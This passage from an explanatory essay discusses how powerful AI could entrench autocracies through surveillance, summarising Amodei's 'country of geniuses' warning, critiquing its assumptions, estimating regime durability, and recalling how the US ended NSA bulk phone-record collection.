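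The same tools would also protect some people who intend harm. A tool that disguises network traffic to hide a journalist's source can also hide someone buying materials for a bomb. Explanation tools and public logs mostly avoid this problem because they reveal what the state does without hiding its targets. But they depend on the state's cooperation, so they would help most in countries that still have independent courts.

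### Amodei's warning of a lasting autocracy

Amodei warns about AI far more powerful than facial recognition. He imagines millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Whoever controlled it could break into almost any computer and make sense of the world's electronic communications. The AI could find pockets of disloyalty as they formed and "stamp them out before they grow". A ruler with this AI might also have autonomous drones, propaganda tailored to each citizen, and an AI strategist to coordinate everything.

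He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, whose governments could use it to get around the usual safeguards. He also worries about AI companies, including his own. Even if several states had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still use it to repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves.

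Amodei wants democracies to use AI to resist autocracies, and to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He points out that the US government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the Constitution, and that AI could now infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He supports new laws against this, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

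His company, Anthropic, sells AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from some of these recommendations. The restrictions on domestic surveillance are an exception, and insisting on them in its dispute with the Pentagon has already harmed the company.

The weakest part of Amodei's argument is the assumption that the ruling side stays united. Autocrats have rivals, who would have reason to fight for control of a system that could detect disloyalty in millions of citizens. Whoever runs the system day to day could protect friends and denounce enemies. Amodei also assumes that ordinary people will have nothing comparable. Barez and colleagues note that capable open models already run on consumer hardware, though a laptop has far less computing power than a data centre, and citizens have no police force to act on what they learn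 from their AI.

### Whether the shift could be reversed

No political system is strictly permanent, but the lower its chance of ending in any given year, the longer it is likely to last. An autocracy with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If surveillance cuts the annual chance to 1 per cent, the chance of lasting 50 years rises to about 60 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is 95 per cent. Nobody has measured how much AI changes these odds, and reducing unrest in bad weather by a quarter falls far short of making a regime almost impossible to overthrow.

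Surveillance protects autocracies from some threats better than others. It works most directly against popular uprisings, and against coups if the ruler also watches ministers and generals. It does less to protect a regime from a lost war, an empty treasury or the ruler's death. A successor might want to reform, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union, and a surveillance system that follows orders would work as well for a reformer as for a tyrant. If AI prevents uprisings and coups but not the other ways autocracies end, change will depend more on people inside the regime and on foreign powers, and less on the public.

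Democracies have reversed surveillance before. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records two years after Snowden's disclosures. Xu observes that digital surveillance kept growing in dictatorships, whose governments pay less attention to public opinion and courts. The American reversal needed a free press, elected legislators, and an insider, Snowden, who decided to break the rules. An agency that can run its surveillance with fewer people will employ fewer insiders who might do the same.
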